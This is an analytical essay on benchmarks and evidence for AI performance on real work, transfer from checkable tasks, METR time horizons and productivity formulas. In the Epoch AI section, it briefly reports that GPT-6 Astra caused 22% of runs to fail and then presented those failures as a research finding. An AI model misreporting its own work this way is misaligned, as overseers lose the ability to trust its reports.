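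A task of median length had a success rate of about 57% in the second quarter of 2024, a log-odds of 0.27. Adding 0.41 a year raises the log-odds by about 2.4 by the beginning of 2030, which brings the success rate to roughly 93%. The projection uses 15 months of data to forecast more than four further years, and the shape of the curve matters most near 100%, where there is little data. Mertens and colleagues got similar results with an alternative formula, which makes the projection somewhat more credible.

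They regard the projection as an upper bound, because growth in computing power may become too expensive and progress in algorithms and hardware may slow. I am less sure that it is one, because the newest models they tested date from August 2025.

 

Leading models have kept improving quickly since then. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174 on Epoch AI's index of general capability in November, higher than the earlier trend predicted. The MIT equation implies that the best models of late 2026 should succeed on about 80% of 90-minute tasks. Running the same task briefs on Fable 5.2 would show whether the projection is too high or too low without waiting for 2030.

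### What short written briefs miss

The projection covers only tasks that passed the screening. Before the test began, GPT-4 removed more than a third of O*NET's tasks, mostly physical work, so "most tasks" means most of the tasks on which a language model seemed likely to help. Mertens and colleagues say they make no claim about all human work.

Turning a task into a written brief can also change the task. One O*NET task is to help students who need extra support outside class. In the brief, a student with dyslexia has an essay due the next day, and the model has to outline how it would run a 30-minute video call. A model could write a good outline without being able to tutor well, because tutoring depends on noticing when the student has stopped following. Another brief, which the rater thought would take a person a week, is to design a nine-month leadership programme for a manufacturer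 with 1,200 employees. Someone who spent a week on it would talk to supervisors at the company's two sites and write far more than 700 words.

This may partly explain why the curve is so shallow. If the model only has to sketch the result, a week's work may be little harder than an afternoon's. Mertens and colleagues argue that the word limit should have made the curve steeper by hurting long tasks most. They add that 84% of answers were under 600 words, so the limit seldom mattered. But models writing outlines would also produce short answers, and raters may have accepted an outline as sufficient because the brief hardly allowed for more.

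Errors in the raters' time estimates would also flatten the curve. Mertens and colleagues calculate that the typical estimate would have to be wrong by a factor of 5.5 to turn METR's slope into theirs, which they consider implausible. When they compared only tasks within the same occupation, the slope was even shallower, at −0.17. The finding that success falls slowly with length therefore seems solid for written answers to short briefs. Tests that require finished products are better evidence on whether it holds for the full work.

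Writing and rating thousands of briefs is also expensive, which makes it hard to keep up with new models. *Self-Building Benchmarks* (Del Rio-Chanona and Einsiedler, 2025) tries to reduce the cost by having language models create the exams. This makes updates easier but gives AI even more influence over what counts as work.

### Three tests with finished products

*What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026) compares three tests in which AI must produce work a client or employer could use. The tests are GDPval, built by OpenAI; APEX-Agents, built by the recruitment company Mercor; and the Remote Labor Index, built by the data company Scale AI and the nonprofit Center for AI Safety.

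| | GDPval | APEX-Agents | Remote Labor Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 1,320, from 44 occupations | 480, from investment banking, consulting and corporate law | 240, mostly design, video and other visual work |
| Source | Experts wrote them | Experts wrote them and made them harder for AI | Real projects by freelancers on Upwork |
| Average time for a person | 7 hours | 2 hours | 29 hours |
| Grading | Experts compare AI's work with a person's | AI checks the answer against a list of facts | Experts compare AI's work with the freelancer's |
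| Realism | Only the necessary files | Many irrelevant files, as in an office | Real jobs, but only the necessary files |
| Best score, February 2026 | 74% | 30% | 4% |

The scores are from GPT-5.2 Pro on GDPval and Claude Opus 4.6 on the other two tests. Both models are now several generations old, so the scores are out of date, but they still show how much a score depends on the design of the test.

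Task length alone can't explain the differences, because AI did much better on GDPval's seven-hour tasks than on APEX-Agents' two-hour ones. APEX-Agents revised its tasks to make them harder for models and hid the relevant documents among files from other projects. It also gave the models 79 special-purpose tools, which Brand and Burnham suspect were clumsier than letting the models write ordinary code. A low score on corporate law in APEX-Agents is therefore not evidence that law is harder for AI than the occupations in GDPval.

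The tools were also a problem in the Remote Labor Index. One of its projects, which took the freelancer 60 hours, is to make a 3D model of a set of earbuds and five animations of their features. Such work often calls for programs like Photoshop, which did not run on the test's Linux computers, and early models had only an hour per project. Jones (2025) reported in *AI still fails at completing real-life work tasks, study finds* that when the index launched, a panel of 40 judges found only 2.5% of the best agent's work acceptable. According to Scale AI, 45.6% of the failed submissions were below professional quality and 35.7% were incomplete or malformed, with problems such as cut-off videos and empty folders.

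Some of those failures seem to have resulted from too little time or the wrong software, but poor tools were probably not the main obstacle. When the developers later extended the time limit and installed more programs, Claude Opus 4.5 still scored only 4%.

GDPval has different weaknesses. Its 74% figure counts ties, which made up 14% of cases, so experts preferred the AI's work in 60%. More than half of the tasks depend on web research, and about 5% assume a date that has passed. One task is to forecast the energy market for the first half of 2025, but a model can now look up what happened.

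None of the three tests lets the model ask a question or receive comments. Brand and Burnham therefore expect that even a model with a perfect score would change jobs without replacing them. People would spend less time producing work and more time planning, delegating and checking. They compare this to how coding agents have changed programming.

Newer tests differ on which occupations to include. Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, criticise choosing occupations by share of the economy or from O*NET. They argue that AI's impact is very uneven and that many tasks can't justify the price of the best models. Their test has 206 tasks in 11 fields where they expect frontier models to matter most, including chip design, biology, finance and law, and it deliberately omits government and real estate. This selection makes sense for tracking the most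 valuable uses of AI, but it is less useful for judging whether gains transfer, because it leaves out the occupations where gains are least likely to appear.

Other tests measure skills that written briefs omit. OSWorld 2.0, for example, tests how well a model can operate a computer. OpenAI's launch page, *GPT-6 Astra*, reports that the model, released in September 2026, scored 72.6% on this test and took about 40 minutes per task. Its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 65.7% and took about 75 minutes.

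### Epoch AI tries to automate its own work

An organisation can avoid the problem of invented tasks by testing AI on its own work. Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?* proposes testing AI on tasks that people do regularly and repeating the tests as models improve. In the first attempt, AI failed every task that one researcher gave it.

Epoch AI repeated the test on a larger scale in October 2026. Six models attempted 11 tasks in graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, data-centre research and experiment design (Mantell and Stewart 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Each model received roughly what a new employee would, including a workspace and a Google account, and had one attempt per task with no human help.

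Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, report that the leading models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements that Epoch AI would apply to an employee's work. This measure differs from the MIT success rate, where 60% means that six answers in ten were usable as delivered. A model could complete none of Epoch AI's tasks and still meet 65% of the requirements on each, and Hong and colleagues write that a manager would have rejected or returned all of the models' work.

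The models did best on clearly defined work such as coding and data analysis, and worst where they had to use judgement. In a pilot experiment it was running, GPT-6 Astra set the answer length limit so low that 22% of runs produced no answer. It then presented those failures as a finding about the models it was testing. Fable 5.1 had plenty of examples of Epoch AI's graphic style but made a chart too cluttered to read easily, while a human designer given the same assignment made a simple one.

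It is hard to judge how far models that meet 65% of requirements are from producing acceptable work. The requirements they met may have been the easy ones, and the share of acceptable tasks need not rise in step with the share of requirements met. Suppose a task has 20 requirements, and AI meets each with the same probability, independently of the others. At 65%, it would almost never meet all 20. At 90%, it would do so on 12% of tasks, at 95% on 36%, and at 99% on 82%. Steady progress on requirements (a rising tide) would then appear as a sudden jump in the share of finished tasks (a crashing wave). Real requirements are not independent, but the example shows that the apparent shape of progress can depend on whether one counts requirements or finished tasks.

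Hong and colleagues dropped a basic chart-making task from the test because Fable 5.1 usually produces an acceptable chart on the first try, and Epoch AI now partly automates that step. Removing tasks once AI can do them keeps the test difficult but hides progress. With the chart task included, AI would have been able to do about one task in 12 instead of none in 11. Anyone who repeats such a test should keep counting the old tasks.

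Newer models have not changed the overall result. In November, Hong (2026) found in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of six models, including these two, met the standard for employees. That month, Mollick (2026), in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, judged Fable 5.2 to be "almost" as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks done on a computer. The two verdicts are compatible. Mollick notes that this definition excludes most actual jobs, in which using a computer is only one task among many. He also notes that AI still falls well behind people in important parts of many tasks, and at Epoch AI a single weak part is enough to fail a task.

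Eleven tasks from one research institute can't represent office work in general, but other organisations could copy the method cheaply. A law firm might collect a dozen recent assignments, give a model the files that a new lawyer would get, and have partners grade the results alongside human work without knowing which is which. The firm should also record how long a lawyer needs to bring each AI draft up to standard, because even a draft that fails can save time. If an assignment would take a lawyer ten hours and the AI draft takes three hours to fix, the firm saves seven hours.

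## Whether ability gained on checkable tasks carries over to other work

When Epoch AI gave models its own staff's assignments, the models did best on coding and data analysis and worst where they had to use judgement. One would expect this if developers had trained mostly on checkable tasks and only part of the benefit had carried over to other work. How much models improve at other work will depend on two questions Toner raises: where else computers can grade answers to hard problems, and how far improvement on those problems carries over. Developers can train a model directly on legal analysis if they can grade it automatically, but they may have little need to if enough ability carries over from mathematics and code.

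Toner's best guess is that developers will learn to grade work automatically in some more areas, though these will cover only a small part of what people want AI to do, and that training in these areas will make models learn so quickly that hundreds or thousands of hand-picked examples are enough for excellent results in a new area. Toner doesn't know how broad such an area would be. One set of examples might cover "manage an online business", or developers might need separate sets for booking flights and scheduling meetings. If they need separate sets, occupations with few workers may wait a long time for theirs.

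Some ability gained on checkable tasks certainly carries over to other work, though how much is harder to determine. Even before reasoning models existed, researchers found that adding computer code to the text a model first learns from made the model better at logic problems that contained no code.

### The transfer ratio

The transfer ratio measures spillover. It is the improvement on tasks left out of the training divided by the improvement on the tasks the training covered. A ratio of 0 means the training helped only with what it covered, and a ratio of 1 means other work improved just as much. A negative ratio means the model got worse at other work.

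How much ability appears to carry over depends heavily on the scale used to measure it. If training on mathematics raises a model's score from 40% to 80% on mathematics problems and from 10% to 20% on legal problems, both scores double, but the mathematics score rises by 40 percentage points and the legal score by 10.

| Scale | Gain in mathematics | Gain in law | Transfer ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
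| Relative fall in failures | 67% | 11% | 0.17 |
| Percentage points | 40 | 10 | 0.25 |
| Log-odds of success | 1.79 | 0.81 | 0.45 |
| Relative rise in score | 100% | 100% | 1.00 |

From the same four scores, one researcher could report complete transfer and another very little, depending on how they measure improvement. The relative rise in score exaggerates progress when the model starts near zero, since going from 1% to 2% counts as much as going from 40% to 80%. The relative fall in failure rate exaggerates progress near the top, since going from 98% to 99% counts as much as going from 0% to 50%. Log-odds treat both ends of the scale alike, so they are a reasonable default.

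No choice of scale solves the problem completely. Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that no measure of AI capability has a unit like the degree Celsius, which is always the same amount of extra warmth. Ten points on a law test and ten points on a mathematics test may be very different amounts of progress. The ratio is therefore most useful when the tests and the scale stay fixed, for example when comparing two ways of training the same model. Anyone who reports a ratio should also publish the scores behind it so that others can recalculate it.

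### Training on mathematics, testing on other subjects

Huan, Li and colleagues (2025) ran this kind of comparison in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* They trained copies of Qwen3-14B-Base, a fairly small open-weight model, only on mathematics problems. One copy learned by reinforcement learning, with a reward for each right answer. Another learned by imitating step-by-step solutions that a larger model had written, using only those that reached the right answer.

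They then gave the models 12 tests in three groups. The mathematics group included competition problems. "Other reasoning" covered science, coding, planning and medical questions. "Non-reasoning" included answering questions about a conversation and following instructions. The table shows average scores in per cent.

| Tests | Before training | Reinforcement learning | Imitation |
|---|---|---|---|
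| Mathematics | 27.7 | 53.8 | 49.8 |
| Other reasoning | 30.2 | 51.0 | 45.3 |
| Other reasoning without the planning test | 36.6 | 46.2 | 37.5 |
| Non-reasoning | 45.7 | 53.2 | 21.1 |

(The paper prints 60.0 as the average for reinforcement learning on other reasoning, but the four scores behind it average 51.0.)

Training a model by imitation raised its mathematics score almost as much as reinforcement learning did, but more than halved its average score on the non-reasoning tests. On the instruction-following test, the model trained by imitation fell from 69% to 42%, while the one trained with reinforcement learning stayed at 70%.

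For other reasoning, whether reinforcement learning or imitation transfers better depends on how gains are measured. Huan and colleagues' table lists Transferability Index values of 79.6% for reinforcement learning and 68.6% for imitation, which match a calculation in percentage points. But they define the index by relative gains, averaged over the tests in each group. By that definition, their scores give 84% for reinforcement learning and 86% for imitation, which puts imitation slightly ahead.

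Most of the apparent transfer comes from the planning test, ACPBench. The base model scored 10.7% on it, and all the trained models scored between 65% and 70%. One of these, a second imitation model trained on solutions written without extended reasoning, gained less than five points in mathematics. Dividing its large planning gain by this small one gives an index of 741.5%, by far the highest in the table. A model that learned so little mathematics probably did not learn to plan from it. Perhaps the base model often failed to answer in the required form, and almost any training on worked problems fixed that.

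Without the planning test, the transfer ratio in percentage points falls to 0.36 for reinforcement learning and 0.04 for imitation. These ratios support the paper's main conclusion, that reinforcement learning transfers better, more clearly than the paper's own index does. They also suggest that about a third of the gain from reinforcement learning carried over, well below 80%.

Huan and colleagues attribute the difference to how much each method disturbs what the model already knows. Reinforcement learning strengthens some of the model's own ways of solving problems, whereas imitation pulls it towards another model's writing. In mathematics, the reinforcement learning model's internal representations moved less than half as far as the imitating model's, and the words whose use it changed most were logical connectives such as "but" and "so". The amount of movement can't be the whole explanation,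 because on the non-reasoning tests the two models' representations moved almost equally far, by 36.9 and 38.2 on the paper's scale, although one model improved and the other got much worse.

The researchers also tested more than 20 reasoning models that other groups had trained. Most of those that did well in mathematics did not transfer their gains to other tasks, and models trained by reinforcement learning again did better than those trained by imitation. Because these models differ in data and size as well as training method, the experiment on copies of one model is stronger evidence.

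### Training agents on office tasks

Surge AI, a company that builds training environments for AI agents, tested transfer with a much larger open-weight model, Qwen3.5-122B-A10B. The training tasks involve spreadsheets, documents, calendars and file systems, and usually take 25 to 40 steps or more. A program checks the final result against a list of criteria. The model learned first from examples and then through reinforcement learning, which gave partial credit for each criterion it met. With partial credit, the model earned some reward in four attempts on 83% of the training tasks, compared with 17% when only a complete solution counted.

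Surge AI held back some tasks of the same kind as those used in training, and the trained model gained 17.3 percentage points on them. The company explains that such tasks are a poor test of transfer because a model can learn quirks of the training environment and its grader that help only there. The gains were smaller on three public benchmarks for agents.

| Benchmark | Gain (percentage points) | Transfer ratio |
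|---|---|---|
| Toolathlon | 9.6 | 0.55 |
| τ²-Bench | 5.3 | 0.31 |
| BFCL-V4 | 3.5 | 0.20 |

Surge AI says that none of the three benchmarks overlaps with its training tasks, but the training collection is called "Enterprise Agents: Toolathlon", so the largest gain probably came on the benchmark that most resembles the training. The company also sells such collections, so it has an interest in showing that gains from training on them transfer. Even so, a ratio of 0.2 to 0.5 is plausible and is in the same range as the mathematics result when the planning test is excluded.

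The examples suggest that general work habits carried over, such as finishing a task and checking the result. In one task, the model had to compare four library reports with a catalogue and write a list of changes. Before reinforcement learning, it found the right evidence but never wrote the list. Afterwards, it wrote the list to a file and checked the contents. It had also learned to look up several unrelated things at once. A model that completes its tasks would be more useful in a law office too, although the advice in a finished memo may still be unsound.

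### A test that would include judgement

All the tests in these two studies have answers that a computer can mark. The studies therefore show that ability transfers between checkable tasks, but they provide little evidence on whether training on mathematics or spreadsheets makes a model better at advising a client.

A researcher could test this by adding blind grading to the same design. The researcher would start with a model that already follows instructions well, so that gains from learning the answer format aren't mistaken for transfer. They would train one copy on mathematics and code by reinforcement learning, and give a second copy the same amount of extra training on ordinary text. Both copies would then write legal memos from the same files, and lawyers would choose which memo in each pair they would rather send to a client. If the lawyers chose the first copy's memo 60% of the time,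 about 200 pairs would give an 80% chance of distinguishing that result from a coin toss. The lawyers' time would cost far less than a trial with hundreds of participants. However, the result would apply to a model small enough for outsiders to train, and ability may transfer more in larger models.

### Acceleration in code and mathematics

Outsiders can't run such experiments on the leading models, so they look at trends. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) examines four measures of progress up to April 2026: Epoch AI's index of general capability, METR's time horizon, an index of mathematics tests, and WeirdML, which tests how well models write machine-learning code under tight restrictions. For each measure, Epoch AI fitted eight curves to the earlier data and checked how well each predicted the later data.

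Progress sped up on every measure except WeirdML. Two straight lines fitted the data best, one for reasoning models and one for earlier models. Reasoning models started with a one-off jump and then improved two to three times as fast as earlier models. Several other curves fitted nearly as well, so the exact rate is uncertain. The cause is also uncertain, because developers began to use more reinforcement learning and more computing power per answer at about the same time.

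Epoch AI warns that the three measures that accelerated mostly cover programming and mathematics, so progress on tasks that require judgement may not have sped up. The WeirdML result suggests that the benefit may be narrower still. WeirdML's tasks are also checkable, but a model gets only five attempts to submit working code and has no outside tools, and Epoch AI suspects that developers haven't trained models for such conditions. If so, the new training did little to speed up progress even on some checkable tasks. This evidence is limited, though, because WeirdML has only about a year of data from before reasoning models.

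Models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on others, but this correlation doesn't prove that ability transfers between tasks. If one team at a company added mathematics problems to each new model's training and another added memos graded by lawyers, scores in mathematics and law would rise together with every release, even if neither kind of training helped with the other. Larger models and better data also raise many scores at once. Showing transfer requires changing the training in one area and keeping everything else the same, as Huan and colleagues did.

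### METR's time horizons

METR measures progress by the difficulty of the tasks that AI can complete. For most tasks, it estimates length by paying skilled professionals to do the work and averaging the times of those who succeed. It then fits the same kind of curve as Mertens and colleagues to find a model's time horizon, which is the task length at which the model's predicted chance of success is 50%.

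A model's horizon measures the difficulty of the tasks it can do, not how long it can work by itself. AI usually finishes such tasks several times faster than people do. A model's chance of success is about even across tasks at its horizon, but it varies from task to task. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, GPT-5 had a horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes. On tasks of roughly that length, it always succeeded on a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. A task's length is the time it would take someone new to the project, such as a freelancer, because the tasks come with all the necessary information.

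By May 2026, METR's tasks were too easy to measure the best models well, and METR warned that its estimates of horizons above 16 hours were unreliable. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report results on longer and harder tasks in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. Horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months, or increasing tenfold a year. The best public models reach up to 27 hours on the new checkable tasks, compared with about an hour in March 2025. On coding and optimisation tasks, models usually match or beat the skilled people METR tested.

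The growth rate of METR's time horizons is more certain than their length. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) accounts for uncertainty in METR's figures for how long humans take on its tasks, which are estimates, often from a few attempts. No version of the analysis changed the doubling time by more than 10%. But if METR's testers were systematically faster or slower than typical professionals, by as much as individual professionals differ from each other, all the horizons would shift by a factor of 2.3. A 27-hour horizon could then be anywhere from 12 to 62 hours.

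A tenfold annual increase adds about 1.1 to the log-odds of success each year, based on the slope that Mertens and colleagues derived from METR's earlier data. In the MIT study of written office tasks, the log-odds rose by 0.41 a year. The comparison is rough because the office data come from 2024 and 2025, and the two studies asked for very different kinds of output.

METR found similar exponential trends in AI ability in other domains, though the level of ability varied widely between them. Even within software, AI did substantially worse when METR's reviewers judged the work as a whole than when it was graded only by automatic tests.

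### What models do when nobody can check the answer quickly

METR's November update also includes judgement tasks. In one, models designed new tests of AI, which METR's researchers scored. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which draws on coverage in MIT Technology Review, reports that METR's staff considered none of these tests useful. But newer models such as Opus 5.5 were "borderline above the bar", whereas models a year earlier were "clearly below" it. Both can be true if the bar is lower than METR's standard for a useful test, in which case the models have improved a good deal but still produce nothing METR needs. In another task, models rated philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

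METR had seen a similar contrast in a single model. In June, METR (2026) gave Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 its 38 hardest software tasks, and the model solved some that no public model METR had tested had solved. But on an open-ended research task, it chose poor measures of success and focused on the wrong information. In November, METR (2026) described a later model, Mythos 5.2, as a substantial step above Fable 5.1 "on verifiable tasks".

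*Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2026) provides the longest record of progress on questions that a model has to answer by argument because nobody can run an experiment, such as those about philosophy and the risks of AI. Rating other people's arguments makes up 60% of the index. Another 20% tests whether a model's opinions are consistent, so that it doesn't, for example, give "A and B" a higher probability than "A". The remaining 20% is multiple-choice questions on decision theory.

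Scores have risen roughly in a straight line since late 2024. The best model in August, Opus 5, scored 73.6. Cooper and colleagues estimate that a perfect model would score about 91, because the human ratings contain some noise. They expect scores on the argument-rating part to start reaching their limit in about a year.

This is good evidence that AI is improving at work that is hard to check, but parts of the index are easy to check. The multiple-choice questions have definite answers, and Fable 5 already gets 98% of them right. Models have the most room to improve on the other parts, but even there a program can check whether opinions are consistent. One researcher rated nearly all of the arguments, and others also rated some of them. The human raters agreed with one another more than the models agreed with them.

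This index rises in a straight line while time horizons rise exponentially, but that difference also doesn't show that judgement is falling behind. METR's horizons rise in a straight line too when plotted on a logarithmic scale. Lewis's objection applies here, since nobody knows how many points on the index are equivalent to one doubling of the horizon.

Cooper and colleagues also found that Fable 5, Anthropic's best model on many other benchmarks, scored lower than Opus 5 on philosophical reasoning. At two other companies, the model that led on other benchmarks also scored lower than another of the company's models. General capability alone would not have predicted which model reasons best about philosophy.

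Choosing research projects seems to be harder for AI. Baig, Joren and Benton (2026), in *TASTE*, showed models pairs of proposals for AI safety research and asked which was better. Fable 5 agreed with experienced researchers on 60% of the pairs, compared with an estimated 77% for another human researcher and 50% for guessing. With only 92 pairs, the margin of error is about ten points either way, so Fable 5 may be barely better than guessing. The test somewhat favours people. Baig and colleagues kept only the pairs on which researchers felt confident and agreed, and a model with better judgement than the researchers would lose points whenever it disagreed with them.

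### Whether the gap is growing

Todd (2026), in *“Unverifiable” tasks won’t stop AI progress*, argues that AI is only a couple of years behind on tasks that are hard to check, and that sceptics mistake this lag for slow improvement. According to Todd, tasks vary in how easily they can be checked, so the usual training methods still work on those that are hard to check but take longer, and some ability also carries over from code and mathematics. Todd allows that AI may be improving more slowly than average at research taste, conceptual reasoning and creative writing.

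In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) see a "growing chasm" between performance on verifiable tasks and on open-ended ones. One plausible reason is that when a computer can check the answer, a model can try many times and keep the best attempt. If each attempt has a 10% chance of success, 20 independent attempts have an 88% chance of producing at least one success. If the model were writing legal memos instead, a lawyer would have to read all 20 to find the good one. Performance on checkable tasks could therefore stay ahead even if the underlying ability transferred completely.

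Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, uses data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally to compare the length of real research tasks that AI completes 80% of the time with the length that benchmarks imply. The benchmark length is 33 times the length in OpenAI's data and 41 times the length in Google's. The benchmark lengths are estimates, because Naam converts scores on Epoch AI's index into METR time horizons. Naam also finds that OpenAI's internal figure grew much more slowly from June to October than the benchmarks implied, though four months is a short period for a trend.

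Naam's gap is about as large as Todd's. If horizons double every 3.6 months, a factor of 33 takes about five doublings, or 18 months, and a factor of 41 takes about 19 months. Todd and Naam could therefore agree on how far behind judgement is today, but they disagree about how fast it is improving.

Suppose AI can now do 32-hour checkable tasks and one-hour judgement tasks, and the horizon for checkable tasks doubles every four months. The table shows what happens if the horizon for judgement tasks doubles at the same rate or half as fast.

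| | Now | In a year, same pace | In a year, half the pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checkable tasks | 32 hours | 256 hours | 256 hours |
| Judgement tasks | 1 hour | 8 hours | 2.8 hours |
| Ratio | 32 | 32 | 91 |
| Judgement is behind by | 20 months | 20 months | 26 months |

If AI improves as fast at judgement tasks as at checkable ones, its level on judgement tasks would match today's 32 hours on checkable tasks in 20 months. At half that pace, it would take 40 months. AI gets better at judgement tasks in both cases, so evidence of improvement, such as the rise to "borderline above the bar" in METR's evaluation-design task, doesn't favour either one.

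To decide between the two views, researchers need to measure the same judgement tasks at several dates, in the same unit as the checkable tasks. They could time professionals on tasks such as designing a test or planning a study, and have experts grade the work of people and models without knowing which is which. The experts should regrade the older models' work alongside each new model's, because their standards may rise as they get used to better AI. Keeping the tasks and the human times fixed also removes many errors from the trend, which is why METR's doubling time is more reliable than its horizons.

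It would still take time to tell whether judgement tasks are falling behind. If each measurement of the judgement horizon is typically wrong by a factor of two, or one doubling, the change between two measurements is typically wrong by about 1.4 doublings. At half METR's current pace, judgement tasks would fall 1.7 doublings further behind in a year, which is not much more than that error. After two years, the shortfall would be 3.3 doublings, which would be hard to attribute to chance. Testing several models a year would give an answer sooner. Newsroom America reports that Matt Putz, one of the researchers behind METR's update, expects trends on tasks that are hard to verify to remain difficult to establish.

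Even if models improved as fast on tasks that require judgement as on checkable ones, it would be unclear whether ability had transferred or developers had trained on judgement tasks directly, with people or language models as graders. The difference matters for occupations that no developer has trained for. A developer could test for transfer by leaving all graded legal work out of one model's training, but including graded consulting reports, and checking whether its legal memos improve as fast as its consulting reports.

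## From faster tasks to the output of jobs, firms and economies

A model that wrote excellent legal memos would have a limited effect on a law firm's output, because memos are a small part of what the firm does. Economists usually add up gains on single tasks using a rule that Charles Hulten proved in 1978, which is accurate for small gains but can be badly wrong for large ones.

### Hulten's rule

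Under Hulten's rule, the overall productivity gain from making a task cheaper is roughly the task's share of total costs times the percentage saving on that task. If contract drafting accounts for 20% of a law firm's costs and AI makes it 10% cheaper, the firm's productivity rises by about 2%. The gain for a whole economy is the sum of this product over every task in every occupation.

The rule can be applied without knowing how the tasks fit together, because a well-run firm has already divided its staff's time so that an extra hour is worth about the same on any task. The hours that AI frees from drafting are therefore worth what they cost, wherever the firm uses them.

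The rule can fail for several reasons. If AI makes drafting five times faster, drafting no longer accounts for 20% of costs, and its new share depends on how much more drafting the firm wants. The freed hours may also be worth less than they cost, for example if lawyers spend them waiting for a partner to review their drafts. The rule also leaves out new services and new ways of organising the firm, because it counts only savings on existing tasks.

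### When the gains are large

For large gains, the result depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily more of one kind of work makes up for less of another. If that elasticity is constant, the formula for the total gain is

U = [βg^(σ−1) + (1 − β)]^(1/(σ−1))

- U is the factor by which total output rises.
- β is the share of working time that people spent, before AI, on the tasks that AI speeds up.
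- g is the factor by which those tasks become faster.
- σ is the elasticity of substitution between those tasks and the rest of the work.

Work that used to take an hour now takes 1/g hours on the faster tasks and still takes an hour on the others. The formula averages these two times, with weights β and 1 − β, and inverts the result. σ determines the kind of average. At σ = 0 it is the arithmetic mean, so U = 1/(β/g + 1 − β), which is the uplift on old tasks. At σ = 1 the formula would divide by zero, but U approaches g^β as σ approaches 1. METR's square-root rule for documents and pull requests is this limit with β = 0.5.

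Suppose that 11% of all work becomes five times faster.

| σ | How the tasks combine | Gain in output | Gain if those tasks took no time at all | Share of time on those tasks afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | In fixed proportions | 10% | 12% | 2% |
| 0.5 | Poor substitutes | 13% | 26% | 5% |
| 1 | In between | 19% | No limit | 11% |
| 2 | Good substitutes | 44% | No limit | 38% |

The same speed-up can therefore raise output by 10% or by 44%, depending on σ. For a small speed-up, σ hardly matters. If the tasks became 10% faster instead of five times faster, output would rise by 1.0% to 1.1% in every row, as Hulten's rule predicts.

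When σ is below 1, the remaining work limits the total gain. At σ = 0.5, output rises by only 26% even if AI does its 11% of the work instantly, because people still have to do the other 89%. If AI did half of all work instantly, output could rise at most fourfold.

Researchers can estimate σ from how people reallocate their time. According to the formula, when some tasks become g times as fast, the ratio of time spent on them to time spent on everything else changes by a factor of g^(σ−1). Suppose coding took half of an engineer's week, then became twice as fast, and now takes 60% of the week. The ratio has risen from 1 to 1.5, so σ = 1 + ln 1.5 / ln 2, or about 1.6. This estimate is valid only if the engineer is free to choose the mix of tasks and nothing else about the job has changed.

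An estimate for one engineer may not apply to a firm or an economy. Within a single project, extra code can't replace a missing design, so the elasticity of substitution (σ) is close to zero. Across an economy, σ may be well above 1 because customers can switch to whatever has become cheaper.

### An estimate from Claude conversations

The 11% and the factor of five come from METR's summary of an estimate by Tamkin and McCrory (2025) at Anthropic. They had Claude read 100,000 of its conversations with users and estimate how long each task would have taken a professional without AI and how long it took with AI. The average task would have taken about 1.4 hours without AI, and AI cut the time by about 80%.

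Tamkin and McCrory then matched the conversations to O*NET tasks. Claude estimated how workers in each occupation divide their time. For example, it estimated that programmers spend 23% of their time writing and maintaining code. Tamkin and McCrory weighted each occupation by its share of US wages and counted no gain on tasks missing from the conversations.

METR's shorthand for the result is 0.11 × ln 5, or about 0.177, which METR gives as roughly 17%. The logarithm comes from applying Hulten's rule in many small steps, which is equivalent to setting σ = 1. A log increase of 0.177 is a rise of 19%, or 1.8% a year for ten years. This would double the growth rate of US labour productivity, which has also been 1.8% a year since 2019. Tamkin and McCrory present the figure as an exercise rather than a prediction because it assumes that universal adoption of 2025's AI would take ten years. Software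 developers alone account for 19% of the gain.

With the same inputs, the annual gain would be 1.3% at σ = 0.5 and 3.7% at σ = 2. The time saving affects the estimate even more. Claude had no record of any work that users did after a conversation ended. If a 90-minute task took 18 minutes with Claude and another 30 minutes of checking and correction, the saving would be 47% instead of 80%, and the total gain would fall from 19% to 7%. The trials that Tamkin and McCrory cite found savings between 14% and 56%, and in one case a loss of time.

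Claude's time estimates are a smaller concern. On 1,000 software tasks, their rank correlation with the recorded times was 0.44, compared with 0.50 for the developers' own forecasts. However, Claude overestimated short tasks and underestimated long ones.

METR's main objection is that a single O*NET task can include work that AI speeds up by very different amounts. For example, O*NET treats preparing invoices, reports, memos, letters and other documents as one task. Suppose an office assistant spends ten hours a week on it, one on routine letters and nine on reports that require talking to colleagues. AI makes the letters five times faster and does nothing for the reports. Only the letters appear in Claude's records, so the estimate applies the fivefold speed-up to all ten hours and counts eight hours saved, when the real saving is 48 minutes. If the assistant then writes many more letters,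 the total time spent on documents hardly changes, and nothing in the O*NET figures reveals the mistake. METR concludes that the records can show a very large speed-up even when the gain in value is very small. It notes that a later study, *The Anthropic Economic Index report* (Appel, Massenkoff and colleagues), gives bounds for other elasticities but still applies one speed-up to each O*NET task.

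Bick and colleagues found another problem with conversation records: the software that sorts them usually has no information on the user's occupation. It put more than 15% of conversations with OpenAI's ChatGPT under "Edit written materials or documents", although only 2.4% of workers are in occupations for which O*NET lists that task. Most people edit as part of other work, such as writing up research or drafting a contract. Bick and colleagues also compared their own survey with the records of three AI companies, and no two of the four sources had a correlation above 0.4. An estimate built on such records may therefore attribute gains to the wrong occupations, which is a serious fault if the purpose is to compare occupations.

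### One formula, two forecasts

Two well-known forecasts from 2024 apply the same rule to total factor productivity (output per unit of labour and capital combined). Daron Acemoglu expected AI to raise it by 0.66% over ten years, while Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel expected 6.8%. The MIT Stone Center's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity* sets out the four numbers multiplied in each forecast.

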